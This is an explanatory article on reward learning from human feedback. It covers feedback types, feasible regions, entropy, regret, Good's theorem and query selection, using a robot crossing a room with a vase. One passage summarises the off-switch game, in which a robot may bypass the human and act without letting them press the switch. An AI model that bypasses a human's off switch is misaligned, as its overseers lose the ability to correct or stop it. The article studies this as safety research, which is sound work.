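# Reward ambiguity and safe stopping in learning from human feedback

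## What does a machine learn from human feedback, and what is reward ambiguity?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from how people react to its behaviour or how they do the task themselves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule in advance that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. A written rule can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collect intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Learning the rule from people is one way to address this problem. The approach became widely known through large language models, but much of the theory comes from robotics and small simulated worlds, where the mathematics is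 simpler.

A machine that learns from human feedback has to infer a person's goal from their behaviour, such as choosing one path over another or pressing a red button. Usually many different goals would explain the same behaviour. Asking for more feedback may not reduce the machine's uncertainty about the goal, no matter how long it keeps asking. This makes it hard to decide when the machine should stop asking and start the task.

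### A robot crosses a room

Suppose a robot has to cross a room from one door to another. A carpet covers the middle of the floor and a vase stands by one wall. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (here, the squares of floor the robot can stand on), a set of actions (a step in some direction), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

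The robot has the floor plan but lacks the reward function. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the usual assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The robot's features are time taken (weight w1), carpet crossed (w2) and closeness to the vase (w3). Summing each feature along a trajectory gives the trajectory's feature counts Φ, and its total reward is w·Φ. Most papers also use a discount factor to shrink the contribution of later steps, but these routes are short enough to leave it out.

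Three routes lead to the far door, and the table gives each route's score under three guesses at w. The heaviest penalty is on closeness to the vase in the "careful" weights (−0.36, −0.48, −0.80), on carpet in the "tidy" weights (−0.48, −0.80, −0.36), and on time in the "hasty" weights (−0.80, −0.36, −0.48).

| Route | Φ: steps, carpet squares, steps beside the vase | Careful | Tidy | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
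| Over the carpet | (6, 4, 0) | −4.08 | −6.08 | **−6.24** |
| Past the vase | (8, 0, 2) | −4.48 | **−4.56** | −7.36 |
| The long way round | (10, 0, 0) | **−3.60** | −4.80 | −8.00 |

Each guess makes a different route the best one (in bold), so it matters which plausible reward function the robot picks.

All three weight vectors have length one, so their squared entries sum to 1. Doubling every weight would double every total without changing the ranking of routes, so only the direction of w affects what the robot should do. Fixing the length removes this harmless ambiguity. The linear form is a stronger assumption. If the owner of the room also minds noise, and noise is not among the features, no choice of weights can represent that preference.

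### Four kinds of feedback

People can teach the robot in quite different ways, and for a long time each way had its own algorithm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single reading for all of them. Whatever the teacher does, treat it as a choice from a set of options C, and translate each option c into a trajectory ψ(c) that the robot could follow. Jeon and colleagues call the translation ψ the grounding. It is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, and a press of a button is not a trajectory. The teacher then chooses approximately in line with the true reward:

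$$P(c \mid w, \beta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

In the Boltzmann model of choice, the teacher is exponentially more likely to pick options with higher reward, and the rationality coefficient β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. For a teacher with the careful weights, the total reward of the carpet route is 0.40 higher than that of the vase route. Choosing between the two, this teacher picks the carpet route about 60% of the time when β = 1 and about 98% of the time when β = 10.

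Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the distribution that assumes the least about a person beyond their choices being good enough on average. A lower β describes someone who settles for less. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue for estimating β separately for each type of feedback, because steering a robot arm through a demonstration is harder than saying which of two videos looks better. The learner's model of the teacher is misspecified when it differs from the teacher's real habits, for example because β is wrong.

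With a perfectly rational teacher the probabilities harden into inequalities. If the teacher chose one trajectory over another, then

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\text{better}) - \Phi(\text{worse})\big) \ge 0.$$

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all reduce to this one form. They differ in which pairs of trajectories the teacher can rank.

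A comparison is the simplest case. The learner shows two trajectories and the teacher picks one, so the option set contains just those two trajectories and the grounding leaves them unchanged. The formula above then becomes Bradley–Terry, a standard statistical model of paired choices. If the teacher picks the carpet route over the vase route, the difference in feature counts is (−2, 4, −2), and the inequality simplifies to 2·w2 ≥ w1 + w3.

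When a teacher demonstrates a task, nobody lists the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues take the option set to be every trajectory the teacher could have shown, which turns one demonstration into many implied comparisons. A teacher who walks the long way round has ranked it above the carpet route (giving w1 ≥ w2) and above the vase route (giving w1 ≥ w3), so time concerns the teacher no more than the carpet or the vase does. The probabilistic version usually works step by step. Trinh and colleagues multiply the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions in the demonstration, scoring each action by its Q-value, the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues also work step by step because, they argue, a person cannot select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects the outcome of an action.

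Corrections start from something the robot has already done or is doing. Say the robot heads past the vase, and the teacher redirects it to take the long way round from the same starting door. The corrected path is better than the original, which again gives w1 ≥ w3, because avoiding two steps beside the vase is worth two extra steps. Jeon and colleagues model a physical push in more detail. The options are all the pushes the person might have given at that moment, and the grounding bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit the push. Larian and colleagues use the simpler two-option version, which compares the original path with the improved one.

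The emergency stop, or E-stop, takes the most interpretation. The teacher has two options, to press the button or to do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing stands for a trajectory in which the robot follows the same path up to that moment and then stays where it is for the rest of the run. If the teacher presses the button just before the robot reaches the vase, the halted run has feature counts (8, 0, 0), since the clock keeps running, against (8, 0, 2) for the full run. The inequality is −2·w3 ≥ 0: closeness to the vase is not a good thing. (The three features contain no penalty for failing to arrive. A fuller model would need one, or standing still would look better than it is.)

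Other groundings of the same button give the press a different meaning. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the human sees the planned path and picks when the run ends, so the options are all the possible stopping times. Unlike under the standing-still reading, a press at step three then also ranks stopping there above stopping at step zero, which is evidence that the first three steps were worth taking.

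### What the feedback leaves open

Each inequality keeps only the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin. The feasible region is the set of weights that satisfy every inequality so far. Reward ambiguity means that this region contains more than one reward function, and it is usually measured by the region's volume. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, computes the volume for weights of length exactly one, while the 2026 paper allows lengths up to one. The share of the space that remains is the same either way, and it is one half after the first comparison.

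The answer "carpet rather than vase" rules out the tidy weights, one of the three guesses in the table. The careful and hasty weights both fit the answer, but they lead to different routes.

A feasible region sorts reward functions into possible and impossible, which works if the teacher never makes mistakes. If the teacher can make mistakes, the learner needs to assign probabilities to reward functions. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, multiplies it by the Boltzmann probability of the teacher's choice under each reward function, and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The learner can combine several pieces of feedback, even of different types, by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each piece depends only on the true reward.

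Entropy measures how spread out the posterior is. With three equally likely guesses, it is 1.58 bits. After the same answer from a teacher with β = 1, the posterior is 0.39 for careful, 0.12 for tidy and 0.49 for hasty, and the entropy is 1.40 bits. If the learner had assumed a perfectly rational teacher, the posterior would be zero for tidy and 0.5 for each of the other two, and the entropy would be exactly 1 bit. How much certainty the learner gains from the same answer therefore depends on the β it assumes. Before it gets an answer, the learner can average the fall in entropy over the possible answers. This average is the question's information gain, and many systems use it to choose which questions to ask.

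Regret measures how well the robot will behave, which none of the quantities above does. It is the gap in true reward between the best policy and the policy the robot follows. Suppose the careful weights are the true ones, but the robot acts on the hasty ones because they are its most probable guess. It crosses the carpet for a reward of −4.08 when it could have had −3.60, so its regret is 0.48. Raw regret means little because it depends on the scale of the reward, so Trinh and colleagues divide it by the regret of a policy that acts at random. A score of zero is then perfect, and a score of one is no better than chance. If the random policy takes each of the three routes equally often, the robot scores about 1.06, slightly worse than chance.

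Entropy does not determine regret, so knowing whether the robot's uncertainty has shrunk does not settle whether it is safe to act. Suppose the teacher had instead demonstrated the long way round, leaving two equally likely guesses, the careful weights and a variant (−0.36, −0.80, −0.48) that penalizes the carpet more than the vase. The entropy is 1 bit, as it was for careful against hasty. But the long way round is the best route under both guesses, so the robot can take it with no regret.

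A reward function is identifiable from a type of feedback if unlimited feedback of that type would single it out. When a reward function is not identifiable, some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback of that type the machine receives.

### Three meanings of "stopping"

The word "stop" turns up all over this literature in senses that are easy to run together.

A learner can decide to stop gathering information from people, and the condition that triggers this decision is a stopping rule. In work by Trinh and colleagues, a robot either requests another demonstration or declares that it has seen enough. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot stops asking once even the best available question is not worth asking. The decision to stop asking does not determine what the robot does next, although in practice it usually starts to act.

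A robot can also cease to act: stand still at the door, or switch itself off. And a human can halt the machine, which is a decision somebody else makes about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, keep these two apart in a small formal model. A robot has an action in mind and is unsure how much the human would value it. It may go ahead at once and bypass the human, it may switch itself off, or it may announce the action and wait, in which case the human decides whether to press the switch. Switching off is worth zero whoever does it. The difference lies in who decides, and on what knowledge, since the human may know that the action is a bad one when the robot does not. (Readers who consult the original should note that its β runs the other way, with zero for a perfectly rational human.)

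In the room with the vase, all three can happen within a minute. The robot stops asking after one comparison, still unsure whether the careful or the hasty weights are right. It could wait at the door, but it sets off over the carpet, and the owner hits the button. The press ends the run and also gives the robot feedback. Under the standing-still reading, it means that halting there was better than carrying on. A well-designed robot would use that feedback even though it had stopped asking questions.

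## Does every new answer reduce the uncertainty?

Whether a new answer reduces uncertainty depends on how uncertainty is measured. If the teacher never makes mistakes, a new answer cannot enlarge the feasible region. Entropy can rise after an answer, but its expected value does not rise if the learner's model of the teacher is correct. Extra feedback also cannot make the robot's behaviour worse on average, provided the robot chooses its policy in a particular way.

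### The feasible region

An error-free answer either cuts a piece off the feasible region or leaves it untouched.

Suppose the owner of the room has the careful weights. The answer "carpet rather than vase" leaves half of all weight vectors of length one. If the owner then prefers the long way to the carpet, one twelfth remains, because the two cutting planes meet at 30 degrees and the remaining weights form a slice covering 30 of the sphere's 360 degrees. If the robot next asks about the long way and the vase, the region stays at one twelfth. Someone who ranks the long way above the carpet and the carpet above the vase must also rank the long way above the vase. In terms of the weights, w1 ≥ w2 and 2·w2 ≥ w1 + w3 together imply w1 ≥ w3. A second emergency stop in front of a second vase would also be redundant, because both presses yield the same inequality.

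After each answer, the weight vectors that fit all the answers so far form a region, which contains the region left after the next answer. The volumes of these regions never increase and cannot fall below zero, so they converge to a limit, the volume of the intersection of all the regions. This intersection contains every weight vector that fits all the answers the teacher will ever give. It includes the true weights, but the argument doesn't show that they are the only ones. With three routes, the robot has only three comparisons to ask about, and a careful owner's answers leave it with a twelfth of the sphere no matter how often it asks.

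A single wrong answer can cut the true weights away for good. A posterior allows for mistakes, but the guarantee it offers is weaker.

### Entropy

Before asking a question, the learner has a prior P(w) and can predict how likely each answer q is. If it averages the posteriors it might end up with, weighting each by the probability of the answer that leads to it, it gets its prior back:

$$\sum_q P(q)\,P(w \mid q) = \sum_q P(w, q) = P(w).$$

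Entropy is a concave function, which means that a blend of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average. Hence

$$\sum_q P(q)\,H\big(P(\cdot \mid q)\big) \;\le\; H\Big(\sum_q P(q)\,P(\cdot \mid q)\Big) = H(P).$$

The entropy the learner expects to have after an answer is never higher than its entropy now. The difference is the information gain, which is therefore never negative. It is zero only if no possible answer would change the learner's beliefs.

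A particular answer can still increase entropy. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.9 to reward function A and 0.1 to reward function B, and asks a teacher to choose between two options, one favoured by A and the other by B. The teacher picks the option favoured by the true reward 90% of the time. If the teacher picks the option favoured by B, the learner's probabilities become 0.5 each, and entropy rises from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

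| Answer | Probability of this answer | Posterior on A and B | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.82 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.095 bits |
| Favours B | 0.18 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit |

The learner starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. An answer favouring B more than doubles that, but the average over both answers is 0.26 bits, so the information gain is 0.21 bits.

A rise in entropy does not mean the learner has malfunctioned. If B is the true reward, the learner started out 90% sure of the wrong reward and has to become less certain before it can become confident in B. One further answer favouring B would bring the entropy back to its starting value of 0.47 bits, but with the learner now 90% sure of B instead of A. A second would lower it to 0.095 bits.

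The average in the proof is also taken over the learner's own beliefs about the reward. If B is true, the teacher will favour B nine times in ten, and the expected entropy after the next answer is 0.91 bits, almost twice the starting value. If the teacher answers at random, so that the learner's model is wrong, the expected entropy is 0.55 bits. In both cases, someone who knew the facts would predict a rise in entropy, while the learner predicts a fall.

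Even error-free answers can raise entropy when the prior heavily favors one candidate. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to the tidy weights and 0.05 each to the careful and hasty ones. The answer "carpet rather than vase" rules out the tidy weights. This leaves two equally likely candidates instead of three unequal ones, and entropy rises from 0.57 bits to 1 bit.

### Performance

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea back to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and sets out the proof as a swap in the order of two operations. Let V(π, w) be the total reward of policy π under weights w. A robot that acts without asking must pick one policy to cover every answer it might have heard. A robot that asks first can pick a policy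 for each answer:

$$\max_\pi \sum_q \sum_w P(w)P(q \mid w)\,V(\pi, w) \;\le\; \sum_q \max_\pi \sum_w P(w)P(q \mid w)\,V(\pi, w).$$

The right side cannot be smaller, because the robot that asks can ignore the answer and use the same policy every time. The theorem is about a robot that uses the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the one with the highest reward averaged over the posterior.

The same result can be shown geometrically. The expected reward of any one policy is a straight-line function of the learner's beliefs, and the best expected reward available is the upper edge of all those lines, which is convex (it bends upwards). *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this convexity to prove that the value of information is never negative. The proof is the same as the entropy proof, but with the inequality reversed. Skyrms shows that the argument only requires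 the learner's present belief to equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, however the evidence arrives. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that act over many steps and describes the result as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, a 1950s result about when every decision maker would prefer one source of information to another.

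Expected entropy and expected performance may improve for the same reason, but they measure different things. A result in *Informational Substitutes* (2017) helps explain the difference: every convex function of a belief is the value of some decision problem. Negative entropy is convex, and its decision problem is faced by a forecaster who assigns a probability to each reward function and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Information gain is the value of an answer to that forecaster, whose problem is different from that of a robot choosing a route.

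In the case of A and B, suppose each reward function has its own best policy, worth 1 if that reward function is the true one and 0 otherwise. Before asking, the robot can expect 0.9. This falls to 0.5 after an answer favouring B and rises to 0.99 after an answer favouring A, and the average is still 0.9. The theorem therefore allows a single answer to lower the expected value. The question provides 0.21 bits of information on average but does not raise the expected value, because the policy for A is still among the best whatever the teacher says. Skyrms gives this as the general condition for zero gain, along with the case in which the learner already knows what the answer will be.

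Many systems act on their single most probable reward function, and extra information can make their decisions worse on average. Suppose only the careful and hasty weights remain, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The robot would act on the hasty weights and take the carpet, which has a regret of 0.48 if the owner is careful, so its expected regret is 0.19. Before moving, the robot asks the teacher to choose between the long way and the carpet. The teacher, who has β = 1, picks the long way. This raises the probability of the careful weights to 0.74, so the robot switches to the long way. The switch is a mistake because the long way has a regret of 1.76 if the owner is hasty, which makes its expected regret 0.46, against 0.35 for the carpet.

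Averaged over both possible answers, the question raises this robot's expected regret from 0.19 to 0.23, even though its expected entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.80 bits. A robot with a Bayes-optimal policy would cross the carpet after either answer, so its expected regret would stay at 0.19. With a more reliable teacher (β = 10), the expected regret of both robots drops to about 0.002.

Skyrms describes a more extreme case, the "compulsive loser", who updates beliefs perfectly and then picks the worst option. Good's theorem assumes a learner who updates correctly, then chooses the best option, and knows in advance that it will do both. Asking must also leave the options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match. A question that uses up the time available for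 the task also changes the options.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, collect the known exceptions to Good's theorem, including cases where other people react to someone having acquired information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and looks for the fault in its assumptions. Those assumptions seem reasonable for a robot with a patient owner and a question that takes little effort to answer, but less so if being questioned changes what the owner wants.

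London and Mohseni also point out that the theorem concerns uncertainty about facts. If the owner has made up their mind, what they want is a fact for the robot to learn. For people who are still undecided, London and Mohseni prove separately that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions. One of these conditions is that people do not expect refinement to raise or lower their valuation of an option on average. The proofs above also rely on this averaging property.

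### Questions that teach nothing

Repeating a question to an error-free teacher is a pure waste, since it produces the same answer and the same inequality. Repetition does help if the teacher makes independent slips. In the case of A and B, asking the same question again brings 0.12 bits on average, down from 0.21 the first time. A long tally of answers can even show how strongly the teacher feels. At β = 1, an owner with the careful weights prefers the carpet to the vase about 60% of the time, and one with the hasty weights about 75% of the time, whereas an error-free teacher with either set of weights would choose the carpet every time. (All this supposes that the learner knows β, and that a person who hears the same question fifty times considers it afresh each time.)

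A learner can also waste questions by choosing them badly. One popular method, volume removal, starts from a sensible idea. With an error-free teacher, a question that splits the feasible region in half guarantees that half of it will go. To extend this to a teacher who makes mistakes, the method updates the prior in the usual way but leaves out the final rescaling. The total probability then shrinks from 1 to P(q), and the method counts the missing part as volume removed. On average a question removes

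$$\sum_q P(q)\big(1 - P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2,$$

which is largest when all answers are equally likely. With K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, noticed that a learner can reach this maximum by showing the teacher the same trajectory twice. Whatever the true reward, each of two identical options has a 50% chance, so the question removes half the volume, and no two-option question can remove more. Yet the answer has halved the probability of every reward function alike, and rescaling restores the prior exactly. In the case of A and B, volume removal would give this empty question a score of 0.50 and the useful one a score of 0.30. (The proof as printed averages the squared probabilities where the formula above squares the averages. The bound is the same, but the printed version would score a perfectly informative question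 at zero. The formula here agrees with what their algorithm computes.)

Information gain avoids the trap. Bıyık and colleagues rewrite it as a difference between two kinds of doubt:

$$I(w; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

H(q) is the learner's uncertainty about the teacher's answer. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, and it is large when the teacher finds the options hard to tell apart. A question with two identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, the lowest possible value. The useful question about A and B scores 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits.

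The same subtraction steers the learner away from questions that are merely hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. Volume removal had still worked well in earlier research. Their explanation is that its optimization problem has many local peaks, so the search usually gets stuck on a decent question before it finds the one that scores best but is useless.

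They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions, simulated a teacher for each, and had both methods choose from the same 500,000 candidate questions. They measured learning by how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, because a pair of identical options was then no longer its ideal question, but information gain still learned faster.

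Fifteen participants taught in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve taught a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were also less likely to say they could not tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information gain.

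The simulated teachers followed the same choice formula that the learner assumed, which is the most favourable case for information gain. The human studies avoid that weakness but are small. The only result here about performance is the participants' preference for the final behaviour, and it covers two simulated tasks.

Both methods choose one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues originally claimed that, for information gain, this is provably close to the best possible sequence of questions. The later journal article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, drops the claim because the value of a further question does not always fall after an answer. In the case of A and B, the first question is worth 0.21 bits, but if the answer favours B, asking again is worth 0.53 bits. A learner that considers only the value of the next question can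 therefore underestimate how much it would learn from asking several more.

### Never growing, always shrinking and reaching zero

Three claims about uncertainty are easy to confuse, and each needs stronger assumptions than the one before. In the table, each condition applies in addition to those on its left.

| Measure | Never grows if | Shrinks with every answer if | Shrinks to zero if |
|---|---|---|---|
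| Volume of the feasible region | the teacher never errs | each answer rules out part of the region | the weights that fit every answer have no volume |
| Expected entropy, with finitely many candidate rewards | the learner's model of the teacher is right | some candidates disagree about how likely each answer is | the questions go on separating every pair of candidates |
| Expected regret | the model is right, the policy is Bayes-optimal, and asking is free and leaves the options unchanged | after some possible answer, the old policy is no longer among the best | the robot ends up with a policy that is optimal for every reward still possible |

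A region can shrink with every answer without its size approaching zero. For example, its share of the sphere could fall to 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16 and so on, always staying above 1/2.

The volume of the feasible region can tend to zero while many reward functions remain possible. Suppose the robot only asks how many extra steps the owner would walk to avoid a square of carpet. It can choose each question to halve the range of possible exchange rates between time and carpet, so the feasible region narrows towards an arc of weight vectors that all have the same exchange rate. Along that arc, the weight on closeness to the vase still takes every value from strong dislike to strong liking.

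## Why do some kinds of feedback settle only part of the goal?

An answer gives the learner information only about the features that differ between the options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the reward depends on walking on a rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching a goal. When a teacher compares two paths that both end at the goal, the choice can show that the teacher dislikes the rug, but it gives no information about the value of the goal. Corrections in the same grid leave the goal's value undetermined for the same reason. A demonstration provides evidence about the goal because some of the paths the teacher could have shown never reach it.

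### How an answer cuts the space of weights

The inequality w·d ≥ 0, where d = Φ(better) − Φ(worse), keeps the half-space of weight vectors within 90 degrees of d. If the owner of the room prefers the long route to the one across the carpet, d is (4, −4, 0). Because the third entry is zero, changing w3 does not change w·d, so we learn nothing about the vase from the answer.

Several answers together leave a cone with flat sides. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, a further answer shrinks this cone unless its direction is a sum of earlier directions, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. The third comparison in the room, "long way rather than vase", was redundant because its direction, (2, 0, −2), is the sum of the other two directions, (4, −4, 0) and (−2, 4, −2).

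Feedback can therefore leave part of the goal unsettled even when the teacher keeps answering. Its directions may all lie in one plane, so some changes to the weights never affect any answer. Or they may cover every dimension but cluster together, so most new directions are sums of old ones.

### Emergency stops and missing directions

Under the standing-still reading, an emergency stop compares a run with a copy that freezes at some state s_t for the remaining n steps. The two are identical up to that point, so without discounting the difference is

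$$d = n\,\varphi(s_t) - \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{t+n} \varphi(s_\tau).$$

Every term is the feature vector of a state on the original run, so the direction d lies in the span of those vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* (Larian et al., 2025) proves this as Lemma 1. The direction from a comparison can lie outside the span, because the comparison can set the original run against one that visits a state with features outside it.

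In the room, a square of plain floor has the features (1, 0, 0), a square of carpet has (1, 1, 0) and a square beside the vase has (1, 0, 1). If a run crosses only plain floor and carpet, every weighted sum of its squares' feature vectors has a zero in third place. The robot therefore learns nothing about w3 from that run, no matter when the owner presses the button.

The button is even less informative in this room than the lemma allows. Time passes whether the robot walks or stands still, so it cancels out of d. A press just before the carpet compares (6, 0, 0) with (6, 4, 0) and gives w2 ≤ 0. Further presses on this route only repeat that inequality, so half of the sphere remains.

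Suppose instead that the robot works in a larger building, where some squares take longer to cross than others and the owner's presses can reflect a trade-off between time and carpet. The presses gradually narrow the range of possible exchange rates between the two, but no run goes near a vase. Every boundary plane therefore contains the w3 axis, and the feasible region is a wedge between two such planes, like a segment of an orange. A wedge with angle θ covers θ/360° of the sphere, so at 10 degrees 2.8% remains. If all weight vectors were equally likely at the start, the entropy of the learner's distribution over them has fallen by 5.2 bits.

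Yet the robot has still learned nothing about the vase, just as when it asked only about extra steps and carpet. Archimedes showed that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so w3 is uniform on [−1, 1] before any feedback. The wedge contains the same fraction of every slice, so w3 is still uniform afterwards, and exactly half of the remaining weight vectors reward closeness to the vase. The wedge also includes (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), the weight vectors of owners who care only about the vase.

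This problem shows up in the region's diameter but not in its volume. Jeon and colleagues track both in their experiments, defining the diameter as the greatest distance between any two weight vectors that still fit the feedback. The wedge has a diameter of 2, the same as the whole sphere.

This ignorance can lead the robot to choose badly. Suppose the middle of the wedge matches the careful owner's exchange rate between time and carpet, and the robot now has to cross the room that contains the vase. A Bayes-optimal robot averages over the wedge, where liking and disliking the vase cancel out, so it treats the vase as irrelevant and walks past it. The careful owner would have preferred the long way, so the robot's regret is 0.88, nearly twice that of the robot that acted on the hasty weights.

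Another region of about the same size carries no such risk. If the careful owner ranks all three routes and also presses the button just before the carpet, about 2.8% of the sphere again remains, but every weight vector in it satisfies w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3 and w2 ≤ 0. None of these vectors rewards closeness to the vase, and the long way is the best route under all of them.

### Bunched directions and the plateau

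When the careful owner demonstrates the long way, the robot learns that w1 ≥ w2 and w1 ≥ w3. The normal vectors of these inequalities, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), are 60 degrees apart, so the two half-spaces overlap in a wedge of 180 − 60 = 120 degrees, which is a third of the sphere.

Suppose a fourth route has seven steps, two on carpet and one beside the vase. Its feature counts are (7, 2, 1), and ranking the long way above it gives the direction (3, −2, −1). This is twice (1, −1, 0) plus once (1, 0, −1), so the ranking adds no information. The same is true for any alternative that saves one step for each square of carpet or vase-side floor it uses. All the directions lie within the same 60-degree fan, so no number of them can reduce the region below a third of the sphere.

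The region approaches this floor gradually. Suppose the directions arrive at random, spread evenly over a fan of angle a. On average, k random directions span an angle of a(k − 1)/(k + 1), so the average share of the sphere left after k answers is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{a}{360^\circ}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

The table compares a 60-degree fan with the widest possible fan, 180 degrees, and with a learner whose every question halves the region.

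| Answers | Every answer halves the region | Random directions over 180° | Random directions within 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 35% |
| 100 | almost nothing | 1.0% | 34% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 33% |

A new random direction cuts the region only if it falls outside the range of the earlier ones, which happens with probability 2/k for the k-th answer. The hundredth answer has a 2% chance of teaching the learner anything. This is true of both fans, but with the 180-degree fan, the rare cuts eventually make the learner certain about the directions in that plane.

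Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, also measure reward ambiguity by volume, and they reach a more optimistic conclusion about random comparisons. They derive that reducing the ambiguity by x% takes

$$k = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

random half-spaces, which matches the halving column. Seven comparisons would then be enough for a 99% reduction. But when all the directions lie in one plane, as they must with only two features, the 180-degree column applies and the same reduction takes 99 comparisons on average.

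The discrepancy arises because Brown and colleagues' proof assumes that the remaining wrong reward functions are, on average, no harder to eliminate than those already eliminated, when in fact they tend to lie close to the true weights, where most random planes miss them. The proof also counts only reward functions that some available comparison would eliminate, so it leaves out any that can never be eliminated, such as the third of the sphere in the last column. A learner that chooses its questions can match the halving column only while the environment offers a question that splits the remaining region in half.

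### Ranking the four types of feedback

In the 2025 paper, Larian and colleagues tested how much ambiguity would remain if a teacher gave every possible piece of feedback of one type. They used a grid with two rows and three columns. The top middle cell has one feature, the other five cells have another, and every run ends in the bottom right corner. They generated three million random trajectories of up to ten steps. For comparisons, a simulated teacher picked the better trajectory in each of three million pairs. For corrections, it replaced a trajectory with the best alternative found from the same starting cell. The demonstrations were optimal trajectories from each of the five non-terminal cells, and the researchers compared each one with 100 random trajectories from the same cell.

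Comparisons left the smallest feasible region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and E-stops. In their 2026 paper, Larian and colleagues found the same order on another grid with two features.

The position of E-stops in the 2025 experiment deserves some caution because Larian and colleagues tested a different constraint from the one in their theory. The theory uses an inequality between a halted and a full run. In the experiment, they excluded weights that gave a positive reward to states where the teacher should have stopped the robot.

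Part of the ranking follows from logic alone. A correction is a comparison between two trajectories that start in the same state. Larian and colleagues point out that demonstrations and E-stops also imply comparisons between trajectories that start in the same state, so these comparisons are special cases of corrections. With exhaustive feedback, comparisons therefore leave no more ambiguity than corrections, and corrections leave no more than demonstrations or E-stops.

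This reasoning does not determine whether demonstrations or E-stops leave less ambiguity about the reward. A demonstration ranks the best trajectory above the rest, while an E-stop may rank one poor trajectory above another. Yet E-stops leave less ambiguity in the room with the vase, the reverse of the result in the grids. The careful owner's E-stops yield w2 ≤ 0 and w3 ≤ 0, which leaves a quarter of the sphere. Demonstrating the long way, with the other two routes as alternatives, leaves a third.

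Brown and colleagues give a simple example of what demonstrations miss. From a starting state, three actions lead to three states, and the expert always takes the best action. The other two states may differ greatly in value, but a learner that gives both a reward of zero will reproduce the expert's behaviour. The mistake matters if the best action stops working and the learner has to choose between the other two.

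### Do the proofs show that comparisons are strictly better?

The 2025 paper states that exhaustive comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of ambiguity than either exhaustive E-stops (Proposition 1) or exhaustive corrections (Proposition 2). Each proof first shows that the comparison region lies inside the other region, then that the two differ.

The first step is sound, but for E-stops the teacher must be able to compare halted runs as well as completed ones. In the room example, ranking the three completed routes does not show whether the owner likes carpet, but a single press of the E-stop would.

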